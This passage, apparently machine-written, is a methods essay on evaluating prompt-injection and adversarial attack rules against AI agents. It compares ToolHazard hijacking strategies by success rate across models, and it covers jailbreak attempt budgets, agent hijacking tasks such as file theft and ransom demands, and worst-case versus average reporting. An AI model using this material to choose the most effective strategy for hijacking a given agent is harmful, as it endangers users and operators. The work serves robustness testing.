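This matters when choosing between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much safer than GPT-5 on tool selection alone, at 32.6% against 59.1%, but the two are about equal on their worst results across the six strategies, at 63.2% and 59.1%.

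The averages also depend on which models the researchers included. If about half of the agents an attacker met ran on models like Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran on models like the other six, reasoning criteria would overtake tool selection as the best strategy on average.

Some of the smaller regrets could be due to chance. With 87 tasks, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of up to 7.6 points if the errors are independent. The regret of 30.6 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro is about four times that, but the regret of 12.2 points on Qwen3-4B is less than twice that, and the regret of 1.7 points on DeepSeek-V3.2 is too small to distinguish from chance.

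Qwen3-4B's best-to-worst range is lower than most models', but it also completed only about 40% of its ordinary tasks. Mou and colleagues think it was too weak at following instructions to follow the planted ones. *ASPI* (2026) likewise says that when agents fail at most tasks, their low attack success rates often reflect a lack of ability instead of resistance. A tester should therefore report how well the victim does its ordinary tasks alongside the attack results.

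The regrets are themselves lower bounds, because Mou and colleagues used six fixed strategies and didn't search for new ones.

Rules for attacking other agents depend just as much on context. Zhang and colleagues tried five attack goals, such as lowering the agent's estimate of its future reward or making its choice of action more random, on 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the estimate of future reward was the strongest most often, but in only 32 of the 80 cases. In the other 48, a tester who used only that goal would have missed a stronger attack. This count doesn't show how much damage the tester would have missed, so the regret in each case is worth reporting too.

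### Choosing a set of rules

Researchers who write programs for hard search problems have dealt with this question for decades under the name of algorithm selection. *SATzilla* (2011) describes the usual "winner-take-all" approach of testing several programs and using only the one with the best average performance. That program can still be much worse than another on some problems.

In algorithm selection, the program with the best average is called the single best solver. The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that always picks the best program for each problem. Among the ToolHazard strategies, the single best solver is tool selection, which scores 56.0%, while the virtual best solver scores 62.3%. *ASlib* (2015), a collection of tests for selection methods, measures the misclassification penalty, which is the same as the regret here. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey,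 recommends judging a method by how much of the gap between the two solvers it closes.

A rule can be valuable even if it does badly on average. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues (2016) point out that judging each program by itself gives high scores to near-copies of good programs and low scores to programs with a small but distinct strength. They prefer to measure how much a program adds to a set of programs. We can do this for ToolHazard by starting with tool selection, adding one other strategy and using the better of the two on each model.

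| Added to tool selection | Its own average | Average of the pair | Largest regret of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important template | 49.2% | 56.8% | 30.6 points |
| Decision hijacking | 47.9% | 56.9% | 26.9 points |
| Multi-turn | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.6 points |
| Reasoning criteria | 34.9% | 60.3% | 12.2 points |

Reasoning criteria has the lowest average of the four strategies but adds the most, closing about 69% of the gap. A tester who can run two strategies should include it, even though it would have been discarded under winner-take-all selection.

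### Equal budgets and equal access

The comparison between the six strategies is meaningful because they faced the same tasks and models. Many published comparisons are less fair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method got 392 attempts at each request and the older one's final text got a single attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

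1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of K = 392 independent attempts succeeds is about 98%. The older method used many queries to develop its text, but its score did not measure this chance.

The formula requires the success rate for each goal, not just the average. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five. The 80% average means that attacks rarely or never succeeded on some tasks, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. The tasks also differ greatly in how much harm they do.

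Attacks can rank differently at different budgets, so a tester should compare rules at several budgets. Andam and colleagues' blind attack, for example, ranked higher for damage when it could reach the full team than when it could reach only some of the agents. The budget should also count everything the attacker uses, which for Wolfpack means both steps and forced actions.

Judging an attack rule also requires knowing what access the attacker had to the agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets its adaptive attacker query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and see its responses. In a separate test, the attacker reuses web pages developed against another agent and can't query the target agent. Reporting the two results separately shows how much of the attack's success depends on practising against the target.

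Even when budgets and access are equal, errors by the judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of outcomes correctly on each. On one system, the judge mostly errs by counting failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, it mostly errs by missing successes, so the measured rate is 46%. Checking the judge against human verdicts separately for each system would reveal the problem.

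### Baselines, exact answers and new settings

A success rate or a fall in score means little without a baseline, such as random noise of the same size. In Zhang and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, one attack made the agents' observations conflict with what their internal models predicted. Averaged over the attack strengths, the success rates were:

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Attack | Share of the damage that noise alone would cause |
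|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 100% | 92% | 55% | 19% |
| R2-Dreamer | 98% | 87% | 65% | 33% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 97% | 63% | 39% | 59% |

The attack leaves Dreamer-Pro with the lowest score, but random noise would have caused more than half of the drop. A tester who looked only at the scores under attack would overestimate the attack's effect.

Timing rules also need a fixed-interval baseline with the same number of attacks, as in Kos and Song's Pong experiment.

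Baselines show how much better a rule is than crude alternatives. A tester can measure how far it falls short of the optimum by trying it on problems small enough to solve exactly. The local best response in poker, for example, came close to the optimum against some opponents but not others. A rule that fails on a three-move game can't be considered reliable, though success there doesn't guarantee success on a larger problem. The small problem should also have the features that make the real problem difficult, such as agents that recover from single attacks or cover for each other.

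Evaluators should then test a rule in settings that its designers didn't use. CAISI's testers developed their attacks in a simulated workplace, and the attacks also worked well in three other environments. Without such a test, a rule may look strong only because its designers tuned it to a few victims.

New settings should include defences and an attacker that adapts to them. Zhang and colleagues tried to protect their agents by compressing the images or smoothing out small details. This restored part of the lost score when the attacker ignored the defence, but less when the attacker adapted to it. Adding random noise lost less of its benefit against an adaptive attacker, but only because it had helped so little to begin with. The difference between ordinary and adaptive attacks is therefore informative only alongside the scores themselves.

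### Choosing the best rule after the fact

The 62.3% for ToolHazard assumes that the attacker knows which strategy works best on each model. An attacker who had results for only the other six models, and picked the strategy with the best average on them, would choose tool selection every time. This would average 56.0%, but only 32.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To do better, the attacker has to test strategies on the victim or know something about it that predicts which one will work.

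Luck also makes the best result look better than it should. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) illustrates this with identical copies of one program whose running time varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with an average of 700 seconds. If ten copies each run once, the fastest takes 70 seconds on average. Someone who reported the fastest time would wrongly conclude that choosing the right program makes the work ten times faster.

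Cameron and colleagues then measured the effect on real programs that solve SAT, the family of logic puzzles that includes 3-SAT. They ran 21 randomised programs 50 times on each of 50 puzzles and counted every run that hit the time limit as taking ten times that long.

| How the program was chosen | Average score in seconds |
|---|---|
| One program for all puzzles | 21,350 |
| Fastest single run on each puzzle | 5,961 |
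| Best average over 50 runs on each puzzle | 8,367 |

About 15% of the apparent benefit of choosing a program for each puzzle came from luck. This error grew with the number of programs and shrank with averaging over more runs. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) avoids it by defining the virtual best solver through expected performance instead of single results.

Luck can also inflate the best score among several attack rules. If six rules all had a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tried each on 87 tasks with independent errors, the best of them would score about 57% on average. In ToolHazard, four strategies scored between 73.3% and 75.0% on DeepSeek-V3.2, so the top one may well have won by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the result on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the best strategy leads the next by 27 points.

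A tester can correct for this by choosing the best rule on half of the tasks and measuring its success on the other half. Repeating the whole test shows how much the results vary. Zhang and colleagues, for example, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. A lead as small as the 3% that *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports for its learned attacker is hard to interpret without knowing the spread between runs.

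However, an attacker who can retry the same task may do better than 62.3%, because only one strategy has to work. Two strategies that each succeed on half of the tasks could together succeed on 50% to 100% of them, depending on how much their successes overlap. Average success rates don't show the overlap, so testers should publish the result of each strategy on each task.

### Average or worst case

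Researchers disagree about whether to report the average result across attack methods or the result of the strongest one. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is only as good as its performance against the strongest attacker, as in the rest of computer security. Attackers don't choose their methods at random, so an average over methods doesn't describe any real attacker. The average is also easy to manipulate. Across all six ToolHazard strategies and all seven models, the average success rate is 39.7%, but it would be 46.9% without the basic combined strategy, which hardly ever works. Adding a useless attack makes every victim look safer without changing the worst result.

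The worst result can only rise as testers try more attacks, so a victim that has faced 60 rules will tend to look worse than an equally robust one that has faced six. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful as an estimate of the chance of success for a stated range of goals under stated conditions. Averages over tasks are useful as such estimates, and two systems are comparable if the tests estimate the same quantity for both.

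Testers can resolve much of the disagreement by taking the worst case over what the attacker chooses and the average over what the attacker can't control. D* is already defined this way, as the damage from the attacker's best choice of attack, averaged over chance. If an attacker wants to hijack a company's agent and knows that it runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, they can choose the strategy but not the user's tasks, so the relevant figure is 63.2%. An attacker who plants one text on a public website, where agents running on all seven models will read it equally often, can't choose a strategy for each model, so the relevant figure is 56.0%.

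An attack rule is hard to judge when nobody knows how much the attacker can choose or find out. A useful practice from algorithm selection is to report how results are distributed as well as their average. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) gives separate results for time limits of 10 and 60 seconds. It also reports how often its method closed all, part or none of the gap to the virtual best solver, and how often it did worse than always using the single best solver.

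A tester who can run only one rule has to choose between a low average regret and a low maximum regret. In ToolHazard, tool selection has the lowest average regret, at 6.4 points, compared with 14.5 for decision hijacking. Decision hijacking has the lowest maximum regret, at 26.9 points, compared with 30.6 for tool selection. Tool selection is the more sensible choice here, because the difference between the two maximums is well within the margin of error. Running both tool selection and reasoning criteria reduces the average regret to 2.0 points and the maximum to 12.2, so a second test is better used to run another rule than to settle which single rule is best.
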